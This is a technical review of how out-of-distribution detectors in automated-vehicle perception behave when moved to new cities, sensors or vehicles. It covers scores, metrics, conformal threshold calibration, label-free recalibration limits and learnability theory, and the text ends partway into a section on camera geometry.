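# Moving out-of-distribution detectors to new cities, sensors and vehicles

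## What an out-of-distribution detector does on a vehicle, and what a move changes

Automated vehicles rely on neural networks that sort what their sensors record into a fixed list of classes, such as road, car and pedestrian. When something outside the list appears, such as a mattress on the road, the network still has to give it one of the known labels, and often does so with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how far an input, or part of one, departs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers build the detector on recordings from one place and one set of sensors, called the source. Moving it to another city or vehicle, called the target, causes problems because ordinary things there also depart from the training data.

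Training an OOD detector in a different country from the one where it runs can greatly increase its false alarms. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a detector called RbA, short for "rejected by all". One was trained on Indian street images, the other on Cityscapes, a collection from mostly German cities. Both ran on the same Indian test images, with thresholds set to catch 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects. The version trained on Indian images flagged 3.9% of the normal pixels by mistake, while the version trained on Cityscapes flagged 80.7%.

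A better threshold would not have helped the Cityscapes version, because this measure already uses the most favourable one, chosen with labels from India. The problem is the ranking, since much of an ordinary Indian street scores higher than the hardest unknown objects. The easier objects still stand out. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Cityscapes version detects 78.9% of the unknown pixels, compared with 95.9% for the version from India.

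Angus, Czarnecki and Salay reported the underlying effect in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019). They trained networks on Cityscapes and compared each class's average OOD score there with its average on the India Driving Dataset (Varma et al., *IDD*, 2018). The scores on the Indian data were higher on average, which they attributed to differences in buildings, road infrastructure and the like.

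### From input to alarm

Whatever the sensor, the path is the same. A network turns the input $x$ into a set of numbers, a scoring function reduces these to an OOD score $S(x)$, and the OOD detector compares the score with a threshold $\tau$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of OOD detectors for image classifiers, write the rule as

$$\text{alarm if } S(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{no alarm if } S(x) < \tau.$$

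The score can apply to a whole image, a pixel, or a single LiDAR point (LiDAR uses laser pulses to measure distance and returns a cloud of 3D points). A whole-image score can show that the camera is pointing at a garage wall, but it is a poor way to find a crate, because nearly all the pixels are ordinary road and the crate hardly affects the score. Driving research therefore concentrates on anomaly segmentation, which is OOD detection for every pixel or point. An image of $H \times W$ pixels yields a map of $H \times W$ scores. The threshold divides this map into flagged and unflagged areas, and neighbouring flagged pixels form an unknown object with an outline and a position. Angus and colleagues suggest that a planner would proceed with caution or hand control to a safety driver, depending on the object's position.

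LiDAR detectors work the same way, with a score per point, but they have far fewer measurements of each object. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) includes point clouds recorded with objects lying on the road. A typical cloud holds around 100,000 points, and only a few dozen of them belong to the object.

The threshold usually comes from data the developers already have. For example, *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system for road scenes that outlines unknown objects using the threshold with the best F1 score, a balance between misses and false alarms, on a validation set. The system also adds up three scores, after rescaling each one by its median and typical spread on validation data. The threshold, medians and spreads may not be right in another city. There is some theory on how far a reused threshold can drift.

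### The scores themselves

For each pixel, a segmentation network computes one number per known class, the logit $z_c$, for classes $c = 1, \dots, K$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Three popular scores need nothing else. Published versions differ in sign, so here they are in a form where higher always means more unusual:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

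$$S_{\text{logit}} = -\max_c z_c$$

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c/T}$$

The first uses the maximum softmax probability, the second uses the maximum logit, and the third is the energy score, where $T$ is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. *From Pixel to Mask*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), explains why people moved on from the softmax version. If two known classes resemble each other, the softmax splits the probability between them, and an ordinary object gets a score that suggests it is unknown. The maximum logit avoids this problem. The energy score uses all the logits together.

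Because of these differences, two OOD detectors on the same network can react quite differently to the same new camera. Take a car pixel with logits 9, 4 and 2. The softmax score is 0.008, the maximum-logit score is −9 and the energy score is almost exactly −9. Now suppose a new camera lowers every logit by 2. The probabilities don't change, so the softmax score stays at 0.008. The other two scores rise to about −7, and a threshold of −8 that worked on the source now raises an alarm on every such car. Real sensor changes are messier than a uniform drop, so this example doesn't show that the softmax score is better in general.

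A nearest-neighbour score works with features instead of logits. A feature vector $h(x)$ is the network's internal description of an image or image region, taken from a layer before the final labels. The developer stores the feature vectors of many normal source examples and measures

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector. A large distance means that nothing similar is in the store. The store takes memory and the search takes time: Zhang and colleagues place nearest-neighbour scoring among the methods that can slow inference by orders of magnitude. In exchange, a developer could swap in vectors from the target without training anything, provided that no unknown objects slip into the new store and so become normal.

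Delić and colleagues replace the store with a compact model of it. They take features from DINOv3, a vision foundation model (a large image model pretrained on broad data), which they keep frozen. They then train small density models to estimate how probable each feature vector is under each known class. They sum these estimates, weighted by how common each class is, to get the overall probability, and treat a feature vector with a low overall probability as unusual.

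All the scores that depend on the network's output stay low when the network is confidently wrong, because nothing in the logits raises them. In one of the Indian images, both networks that Angus and colleagues tested mistook an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi, for a car, and its OOD score was about the same as those of the real cars around it.

### Scoring pixels or whole masks

A pixel-level method scores each pixel more or less on its own, so its output tends to be speckled. Shadows, distant objects and the borders between classes get high anomaly scores because the network's predictions are uncertain there even in familiar streets.

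Mask-level methods start from networks such as Mask2Former, which propose regions, called masks, and attach class probabilities to each. One approach gives every mask a single OOD score and then combines the masks into a pixel map. RbA, the OOD detector in the Indian test, gives a high score to pixels that no known-class mask covers. Both approaches use some notion of an object. Pixel-level methods lack one, and Laskar and colleagues say this is why they flag many random pixels. But the notion is learned in the source training, and it can be wrong for an entire object at once. On the LiDAR data of Nekrasov and colleagues, a Mask2Former-style network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty, and the chair got a low OOD score.

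Masks can also be added afterwards. Delić and colleagues run SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model, over the image and average the pixel scores inside each of its masks. This removes speckle, but a few noisy pixels can raise the score of a whole stretch of pavement. To prevent that, the system prompts SAM3 with the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and sets the score of every matching region to the lowest value in the image. They note that other domains would need other prompts. The list is worth rechecking even for a new city. Hazards in the Indian test set include piles of sand and deep potholes, which SAM3 could plausibly match to "terrain" or "road", though nobody seems to have checked this.

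### Outlier exposure

So far the network has seen only normal data. Outlier exposure changes that by training it on stand-in unknown objects. The original version adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on normal examples $x$. The second pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on stand-ins $x'$, and $\beta$ weights the second term. To make stand-ins for driving, developers commonly cut objects out of general photo collections such as COCO and paste them into street scenes.

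Fine-tuning with stand-ins can improve detection greatly. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, using a network built on DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3. Without stand-ins, a score based on the spread of the class probabilities reached an average precision (AP) of 42.7% on a road-obstacle benchmark. Fine-tuning with COCO objects raised this to 81.5%. The survey also warns that a network may overfit to its stand-ins, and that there is little research on how to choose them.

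Evidence from image classification supports this worry. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found outlier exposure nearly unbeatable on small benchmarks but disappointing on large ones. They attribute the difference to the stand-ins, which happened to resemble the test unknowns on the small benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern. The choice of stand-ins is therefore one more assumption that a moved OOD detector brings from the source, since pasted sheep and suitcases may not resemble the objects that fall off lorries at the target.

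### Two kinds of shift

A move can cause semantic shift, where objects appear that belong to none of the training classes, such as a water tank on the road for a network trained on Cityscapes. It can also cause covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but known things look different or the sensor measures them differently, as when a cheaper camera records a pedestrian.

Wang and colleagues formally define covariate shift and semantic shift in terms of an input $X$ and its class $C$. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, $P_{\text{test}}(X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X)$, but the relation between input and class, $P(C \mid X)$, does not. Under semantic shift, $P(C \mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ does not. The second definition is hard to apply literally on a road, where a new object such as a water tank also changes the pixels. In practice, people treat anything outside the class list as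 a semantic shift, however it looks.

Usually a moved OOD detector should tolerate covariate shift and flag semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) named this requirement in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In one of their examples, a system learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays from a single source. It should treat chest X-rays from other hospitals or machines as normal, but not a scan of a hand. Earlier benchmarks either left out such shifted but normal images or treated them as unknown.

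Detectors perform worse when the test includes normal images that look different. Zhang and colleagues started with ordinary photographs and added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the same classes to the normal set. On the harder unknown images, most methods lost more than 10% in AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate normal from unknown. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. These are photographs of single objects rather than streets, but the detectors fail as they did in the Indian example, by giving high scores to normal things that look different.

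The same experiment gives a reason not to tolerate too much covariate shift. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the shifted ones were added. Zhang and colleagues argue that flagging shifted images is wrong because a person would still recognise the dog in them. That is fair if the classifier recognises it too, but if it does not, an OOD detector that does not flag the image lets a wrong label through. How much shift to tolerate therefore depends on how well the main perception network performs on the target, which someone has to measure separately.

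Some monitors instead warn when a vehicle has left its operational design domain, the places, roads and conditions for which its makers designed it. Such a monitor should flag both kinds of shift. Fog or a dirty lens adds no new class of object, but it may put the vehicle in conditions its makers never tested. An OOD detector with one score and one threshold cannot ignore fog while looking for mattresses and also report fog as a reason to stop, so a fleet that needs both functions needs two outputs. After an approved move to a new city, the design-domain monitor also needs a new reference for normal conditions, or it will flag the whole city.

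### Deciding what counts as normal after the move

The auto-rickshaw is a hard case. Cityscapes has no class for it, so for a network trained on that dataset it is a semantic shift, which the OOD detector should flag. But on an Indian street it is an ordinary vehicle. No formula determines which view is right, and researchers have made different choices.

Angus and colleagues count auto-rickshaws as unknown and cars as normal, and leave everything else in the Indian images out of the evaluation. *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (2022) uses the whole Indian dataset as its out-of-distribution test for a network trained on Cityscapes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark by Chan and colleagues, labels anything that does not clearly fit a Cityscapes class as an anomaly, except for ambiguous cases, such as those from a strong change of domain, which it labels "void" and does not score.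 An annotator following these rules could justify either label for an auto-rickshaw. Laskar and colleagues chose void, reasoning that auto-rickshaws are common.

Marking auto-rickshaws as void is sensible for a benchmark, since it penalises neither answer. But it also means that the 3.9% false-alarm rate of the version trained in India excludes any alarms on auto-rickshaws. A vehicle in service would meet auto-rickshaws on every trip, and an alarm on each of them would make the OOD detector useless, whatever its benchmark score.

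Before the move, somebody has to decide how the detector should treat each common local object. The auto-rickshaw could become a known class, which takes labels and training. It could stay unknown and keep raising alarms. Or it could go on a list of objects that should raise no alarm even though the network has no class for them. The list takes little work, but it removes the warning when the network badly mislabels the object. Treating an auto-rickshaw as a car is probably harmless most of the time, but treating part of it as road is not. Angus and colleagues saw networks give different parts of one auto-rickshaw different labels.

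The right labels for even ordinary things depend on where a vehicle drives. Indian roads often have no clear edge, so Laskar and colleagues count the drivable strip beside the road as road. They treat traffic cones as anomalies, but a fleet that works around construction sites would probably want cones as a known class.

### Measuring whether it works

Three metrics appear in nearly all the evidence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; guessing gives 50%. AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch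 95% of the unknown ones, so lower is better.

They can disagree badly. Imagine a LiDAR scan with 10,000 normal points and 20 unknown ones. Ranked by score, 100 normal points come first, then the 20 unknown points, then the other 9,900 normal points. A second scan has the same ranking, except that two of the unknown points fall below 8,000 normal points.

| Position of the 20 unknown points | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
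|---|---|---|---|
| All directly below the top 100 normal points | 99.0% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| 18 in that position, 2 below 8,000 normal points | 91.1% | 7.6% | 80.0% |

In the first row, five out of six flagged points are false alarms at the threshold where the OOD detector catches every unknown point, even though the AUROC is 99%. AP reflects this because it compares the unknown points with the false alarms, not with the many easy normal points. In the second row, just two hard-to-detect unknown points raise FPR95 from 1% to 80%. The Cityscapes version of RbA behaves similarly. It finds most unknown pixels at a modest false-alarm rate, but the rest make its FPR95 very poor.

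Real LiDAR results can look just as contradictory. The maximum-logit score that Nekrasov and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 84.5%, an AP of 0.95% and an FPR95 of 81.5%. Someone who saw only the AUROC might judge it good enough to use on a vehicle.

AP depends on the share of unknown pixels in the test set, which matters when comparing places. A random score gets an AP equal to that share. Laskar and colleagues put it at about 14% in one popular anomaly benchmark and about 2% in their own still images from India. An OOD detector can therefore lose AP in a move because the target images contain fewer hazards. FPR95 does not depend on the share, but papers outside driving sometimes define it the other way round. Yang and colleagues, for example, set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass and report how many unknown images also pass.

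Counting pixels also gives large objects more weight. Shoeb and colleagues recommend adding an F1 score computed over objects, treating each connected group of pixels as one object, so that a brick counts as much as a sofa.

AUROC and AP summarize performance across all thresholds, and FPR95 uses a threshold chosen from the test labels, so none of them measures how the detector performs at the threshold the vehicle uses. To evaluate a moved OOD detector, one also wants the false-alarm rate and the share of hazards caught at that threshold.

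### How much retraining is "little"

Claims that a method adapts with little or no retraining can mean quite different amounts of work. From least to most:

1. Nothing changes. The model and the threshold go to the target as they are.
2. The threshold changes and the model does not; this is recalibration. Normal images from the target are enough to set a false-alarm rate, but it takes examples of unknown objects to find out what the new threshold misses. Because the ranking of the scores stays the same, AUROC, AP and FPR95 do not move at all.
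3. The normalisation statistics change. These are stored averages and spreads that rescale values inside the network or in the score. One variant of the maximum logit, for instance, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation for each class. Recomputing such numbers on target images involves no training in the usual sense, but it can change the ranking, for better or worse.
4. A few layers change, while the bulk of the network stays frozen. Retraining only the small density models of Delić and colleagues on target features would be an example. Their training recipe uses class labels, so it would need labelled images from the target or some substitute for them.
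5. The full model changes. The version of RbA trained in India belongs here. It had a training set of 3,436 Indian images with a class label on every pixel, and its FPR95 of 3.9% is a reference point for the cheaper repairs.

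## What theory says about reusing a threshold without new labels

Suppose an OOD detector's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for ordinary source inputs, mean 3 for unknown objects, and standard deviation 1 for both. A threshold of 1.645 raises false alarms on 5% of the ordinary inputs and catches 91% of the unknown objects. Now suppose that moving the detector changes every score by the same amount, while the threshold stays at 1.645.

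| Change to every score | False alarms | Unknown objects caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 98.3% |
| +1 | 26% | 99% | 98.3% |
| −1 | 0.4% | 64% | 98.3% |

AUROC, AP and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so they would not show either failure. Engineers would soon notice the 26%. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the OOD detector misses more than a third of the unknown objects, and the only visible sign is that alarms have become rarer, which looks like an improvement.

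Recalibrating the threshold to the score that 5% of ordinary target inputs exceed fully fixes both cases. But a move may shift some scores more than others. Suppose ordinary scores rise by 1 because the streets are more cluttered, while the scores for a mattress stay the same. Restoring the 5% false-alarm rate then requires a threshold of 2.645, which lowers detection to 64%. The developer could not detect this loss from ordinary target inputs alone, because their false-alarm rate would still be 5%.

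### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee on false alarms. The developer sets aside $n$ ordinary inputs that played no part in training and records their scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$. A new input with score $S$ then gets a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n + 1},$$

which is small when few of the stored scores are as high as the new one. The OOD detector raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the developer will accept. With 999 stored scores and $\alpha$ = 5%, that means an alarm whenever the new score ranks in the top 50 of the 1,000.

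The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. An ordinary new input is then equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 50 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top 50. Ties can only make alarms rarer. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how good the OOD detector is.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but a developer has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky set can give too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use. They offer a stricter method whose false-alarm limit holds for the developer's particular set with a chosen probability, but it detects fewer outliers.

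The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the OOD detector catches anything. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated two scores that both had an AUROC of 90%. They used 1,000 calibration points and a standard procedure that limits false alarms to 10% of all alarms on average. Each test batch had 1,000 inputs, 5% of them anomalies. One score found 49.5% of the anomalies and the other found 0.02%, because the first ranked many more anomalies above nearly all the normal data. AUROC hardly reflects this difference.

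Exchangeability is already doubtful on a single vehicle, because consecutive frames and neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, list dependence in time and space as typical violations. Moving the detector breaks exchangeability outright. In the +1 example, 26% of ordinary target inputs would get a p-value of 5% or less, so conformal calibration on source data gives the same outdated threshold. Calibrating on ordinary inputs from the target restores the guarantee, but someone has to check that those inputs are ordinary.

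### What weighting can repair

Some moves change only the mix of conditions. Suppose 10% of the source images are taken at night, and the OOD detector raises false alarms on 23% of those but on only 3% of the daytime images. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%. In a target where half the images are taken at night, the overall rate rises to 13%, even though the rates for night and daytime images are unchanged.

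Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for this. Each calibration input gets a weight $w(x)$, which says how much more common such inputs are in the target than in the source. In the example, night images get a weight of 5 and daytime images a weight of 5/9. The p-value then adds up weights instead of counting scores:

$$p_w = \frac{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S\}}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

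The guarantee holds in the target if the weights are correct. A developer can estimate them without class labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and converting its output probabilities into odds.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aerofoils, predicting intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Under a shift, the unweighted intervals contained it 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. These results are encouraging, but each measurement had only five input variables, and they created the shift by resampling the same data, so the method's assumptions were guaranteed to hold.

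One of those assumptions is overlap, which means that anything that occurs in the target must also have some chance of occurring in the source. Reweighting images of German streets cannot account for auto-rickshaws, which don't occur there. A new camera may cause a worse problem. If its noise pattern identifies every image it takes, a good classifier separates source from target perfectly, and the estimated weights become useless. In the aerofoil experiment, the random forests sometimes estimated the probability of "target" as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the experimenters had to cap it.

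Even with overlap, weighting uses up data. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration inputs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the night-driving example, 1,000 source images have an effective size of only 360. Hennhöfer and Preisach add that two calibration sets with the same effective size can still behave differently, because detection depends on how much weight the highest scores have.

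The other assumption is that ordinary inputs of the same kind get the same scores in both places. Weights based on time of day cannot correct for a lens that blurs every night image. Developers could describe the images in more detail, but that makes overlap harder to achieve. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest weighting on a few variables when the whole shift acts through them. That might suit a change in the proportion of night driving or motorway driving better than a change of sensor.

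A small labelled sample from the target can reveal a bad correction. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a test that compares the weighted source scores with those of the labelled target sample. If the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain, either the weights are wrong or the relation between inputs and labels has changed, but the test cannot show which. *WATCH* (2025) builds a similar test for systems in use, based on extreme weighted p-values, and it has the same limitation.

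Without labels, a fleet operator can at least monitor whether the incoming data has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total that starts at 1 and, in one version, is multiplied by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for each new p-value $p$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the stream behaves like the calibration data and the p-values meet some technical conditions, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

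This version would miss the dangerous case in the first table, because falling scores produce large p-values, which shrink the total. It also cannot identify the cause of a change. In their demonstration, the total rose because the share of anomalies in the stream was growing, but ordinary inputs that get high scores from the OOD detector could produce the same rise.

### Two worlds with the same data

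Balachandran (2026) proves in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this ambiguity is unavoidable. Suppose a threshold gave false alarms on 10% of ordinary inputs before the move, and 14.5% of all inputs exceed it afterward. Ordinary things in the new city may score higher. Or ordinary scores may be unchanged, and 5% of the stream may now consist of unknown objects that all score above the threshold. Both cases can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

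The theorem turns this into a limit on detection. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of outliers in the second world. Take any rule that sets its threshold from source scores and unlabelled target data alone. If it keeps false alarms at or below $\alpha$ in the first world, then in the second world it catches at most this share of the outliers:

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

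To prove this, let $P(t)$ be the share of ordinary source scores above $t$, and let $\tau_0$ be the old threshold, so $P(\tau_0) = \alpha$. Let $Q(t)$ be the share above $t$ among only the ordinary source scores that exceed $\tau_0$. Then $Q(t) = 1$ for $t < \tau_0$, and $Q(t) = P(t)/\alpha$ for $t \ge \tau_0$.

- World A has no outliers, but its ordinary scores have drifted, so that the share above $t$ is now $(1-\pi)P(t) + \pi Q(t)$.
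- World B has no drift, but a share $\pi$ of its stream consists of outliers whose scores follow $Q$. The share of the whole stream above $t$ is again $(1-\pi)P(t) + \pi Q(t)$.

The unlabelled data are the same, so the rule picks the same threshold $\tau$ in both worlds. (A rule that involves chance picks from the same distribution of thresholds, and the argument still holds.) If $\tau$ were below $\tau_0$, the false-alarm rate in world A would be at least $(1-\pi)\alpha + \pi$, which is more than $\alpha$. So $\tau$ is at least $\tau_0$, where $P(\tau) = \alpha Q(\tau)$, and the false-alarm rate in world A is

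$$(1-\pi)\,\alpha\, Q(\tau) + \pi\, Q(\tau) = Q(\tau)\,\big[\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)\big].$$

If this is at most $\alpha$, then $Q(\tau)$, the share of outliers that the rule catches in world B, is at most $\kappa$.

With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\pi$ = 5%, the ceiling is 69%. The formula gives these values for other cases:

| Permitted false alarms | Outliers 0.1% | Outliers 1% | Outliers 5% | Outliers 10% |
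|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

The ceiling depends mostly on the ratio of outliers to permitted false alarms. Hazards are rare on roads, but a usable false-alarm rate must also be low, so the ratio can still be high. In a LiDAR scan with 100,000 points, 30 of them on an unknown object, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a ceiling of 97%, but around 1,000 ordinary points raise alarms. Cutting those to about 30, so that false alarms don't outnumber the object's points, lowers the ceiling to 50%.

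The ceiling is a worst case that applies when outliers score like the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary source inputs (the top tenth if $\alpha = 0.1$). It no longer applies if operators assume that real hazards score higher than those inputs, even after ordinary scores have drifted. That assumption may well hold for many objects, but unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

Labels also remove the limit. Someone who knows which inputs are ordinary can keep false alarms at 10% in both worlds and catch every outlier in world B. A few labels may be enough if people inspect the right inputs. In the example with 14.5% of inputs above the old threshold, about a third of those inputs would be unknown objects in world B, and none would be in world A. If people inspected ten of them at random in world B, all ten would be ordinary only about 1.5% of the time.

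Better cameras or extra sensors could distinguish some situations that produce identical detector scores, since the underlying images may still differ. They can't distinguish all of them, because an auto-rickshaw looks the same whether the developer counts it as an ordinary vehicle or an unknown object.

### Recalibrating without labels

Balachandran also proposes a method that accepts this limit. CDC, short for certified decontaminated calibration, leaves the OOD detector unchanged and sets a new threshold from a mixed, unlabelled stream. It works as follows:

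1. Collect a window of $n$ recent target scores and compute a conformal p-value for each one against the stored source scores.
2. Estimate the share of outliers. Without drift or outliers, about half the p-values would exceed 0.5, so a shortfall suggests outliers. The estimate is $\hat\pi = 1 - \#\{p_i > 0.5\}/(0.5\,n)$.
3. Add a safety margin of $2\sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2n)}$ for sampling error, where $\eta$ is a small permitted chance of failure. Keep the result between 0 and 1 and call it $\hat\pi_{\text{up}}$.
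4. Set the threshold so that a share $\alpha(1-\hat\pi_{\text{up}}) - \varepsilon_n$ of the window lies above it, where $\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2n)} + 1/n$ is another margin for sampling error.
5. Use this threshold for the next batch of inputs, then refresh the window and repeat.

For example, with $\alpha$ = 10% and $\eta$ = 5%, if 1,800 p-values in a window of 4,000 scores exceed 0.5, the estimated share of outliers is 10%, or 14.3% with the margin. The new threshold then flags the top 6.4% of the window.

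CDC limits the false-alarm rate without identifying which inputs are outliers. Apart from sampling error, it flags at most $\alpha(1-\hat\pi_{\text{up}})$ of the stream, and ordinary inputs make up $1-\pi$ of the stream. Even if every flagged input is ordinary, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most $\alpha(1-\hat\pi_{\text{up}})/(1-\pi)$. This is no more than $\alpha$ as long as the estimate $\hat\pi_{\text{up}}$ is at least $\pi$.

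The drift determines whether the estimated share of outliers is high enough. If ordinary scores rise, their p-values fall and CDC counts some ordinary inputs as outliers, which is safe because it raises the estimate. If ordinary scores fall, the estimate can be too low, but this does little harm when outliers are rare. With 5% outliers and an estimate of zero, the bound on false alarms is 10.5% rather than 10%. A developer can instead use a fixed upper limit on the share of outliers. This seems more natural on roads, where hazards are rare and a generous limit has little downside.

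Balachandran tested CDC in 96 settings. A threshold set on training data to give 10% false alarms gave 19.4% on average. CDC brought this down to 4.2% across 1,695 test runs with noticeable drift and at most 10% outliers, and no run exceeded 7.5%. It kept a median of 67% of the detection rate of a threshold set with labels. This is close to the 69% ceiling but doesn't show that CDC is nearly optimal, because the test outliers were easier than the theorem's worst case. Part of the loss also comes from the safety margins, which left more than half of the permitted false alarms unused.

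The tests used standard image, text and document collections, with no driving data. The drift was also mild compared with a move, since it arose between the training and test parts of the same collections. Even so, simple corrections did poorly. Re-centring the stored data recovered none of the gap because the features' spread had changed but their average had not. Correcting both the average and the spread recovered about 75% of the gap when the drift was known exactly, but only about 38% when the correction had to be estimated from the stream.

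CDC's margins would be a problem if it were applied to single pixels or LiDAR points. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with $\eta$ still at 5%, $\varepsilon_n$ alone reaches or exceeds that rate unless the window holds nearly two million independent scores. With fewer scores, CDC sets an infinite threshold and flags nothing, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless on a vehicle.

Two million pixels are easy to collect, but they are far from independent. For example, a camera records the same mattress in many consecutive frames. Balachandran gives a version of the guarantee for data that arrive in blocks of dependent observations. For a window of 4,000 with blocks of up to 100, its margin is about 0.4, far larger than any sensible false-alarm rate. But the uncorrected method stayed within its limit in all 840 runs where outliers arrived in bursts, so the margin may be much too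 pessimistic.

### When learning to detect the unknown is possible at all

The results so far concern only the threshold, with the score held fixed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method that trains only on normal data can learn to separate normal from unknown data. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every pair of normal and unknown distributions under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, no such algorithm exists, except in trivial cases.

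Overlap between the normal and OOD distributions is one obstacle. A patch of sand could be an ordinary verge or a heap that fell off a lorry. Whether flagging it reduces the total error depends on how common such heaps are, and normal training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues prove that any overlap makes OOD detection unlearnable with a single normal class and the usual neural networks or scores. They suspect there are exceptions with several normal classes.

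Even if normal and unknown inputs never overlap, a detector may not be able to learn to separate them. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be either unknown or a normal one that the sample missed. For fully connected networks, and for thresholds on the softmax or energy score, Fang and colleagues show that learning works for all non-overlapping pairs of normal and unknown distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital cameras technically meet this condition, but they can produce so many different images that meeting it is of little practical help.

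More useful escapes put limits on the data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition so that the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions involved. Non-overlap still was not enough, but these additional assumptions were:

| Assumption added to non-overlap | Does a number of examples fixed in advance suffice? |
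|---|---|
| Unknown inputs keep a minimum distance from normal ones | Yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| The normal or the unknown distribution has a smooth density | Yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| The normal region is convex (without dents or holes) and the normal distribution has a density | No, not even with a bounded size |

The minimum distance is the easiest of these to connect with practice. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour scoring becomes reliable with enough data if such a distance exists, the input space is compact (roughly, limited in extent) and the normal classes are themselves learnable. A mattress may well be far from any of the stored road features, but a pile of sand beside an unpaved road may not be. The distance also depends on the features and the training, as the results of the two versions of RbA on the Indian images showed.

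Both papers also assume that the normal inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a move violates this. An image of an ordinary Indian market can be far from every image in a nearest-neighbour store of German streets, however many the store holds. Adding ordinary images from the target can help in this case, but adding more source data does not.

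## Experiments that change only the image quality, the sensor or the vehicle

A new camera, LiDAR or vehicle body can make an OOD detector treat ordinary scenes as unfamiliar, even in the same city, because it changes how the sensors record the streets. Simple geometry predicts some of these changes before anyone collects data.

### What the geometry predicts

An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ is about $fH/Z$ pixels high in a camera image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A 30 cm box at 50 m is therefore 12 pixels high with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, but only 6 with a focal length of 1,000. On a sensor 1,920 pixels wide, the shorter focal length widens the view from about 51 to 88 degrees. Software can enlarge the image until the box is 12 pixels high again, but this adds no detail.

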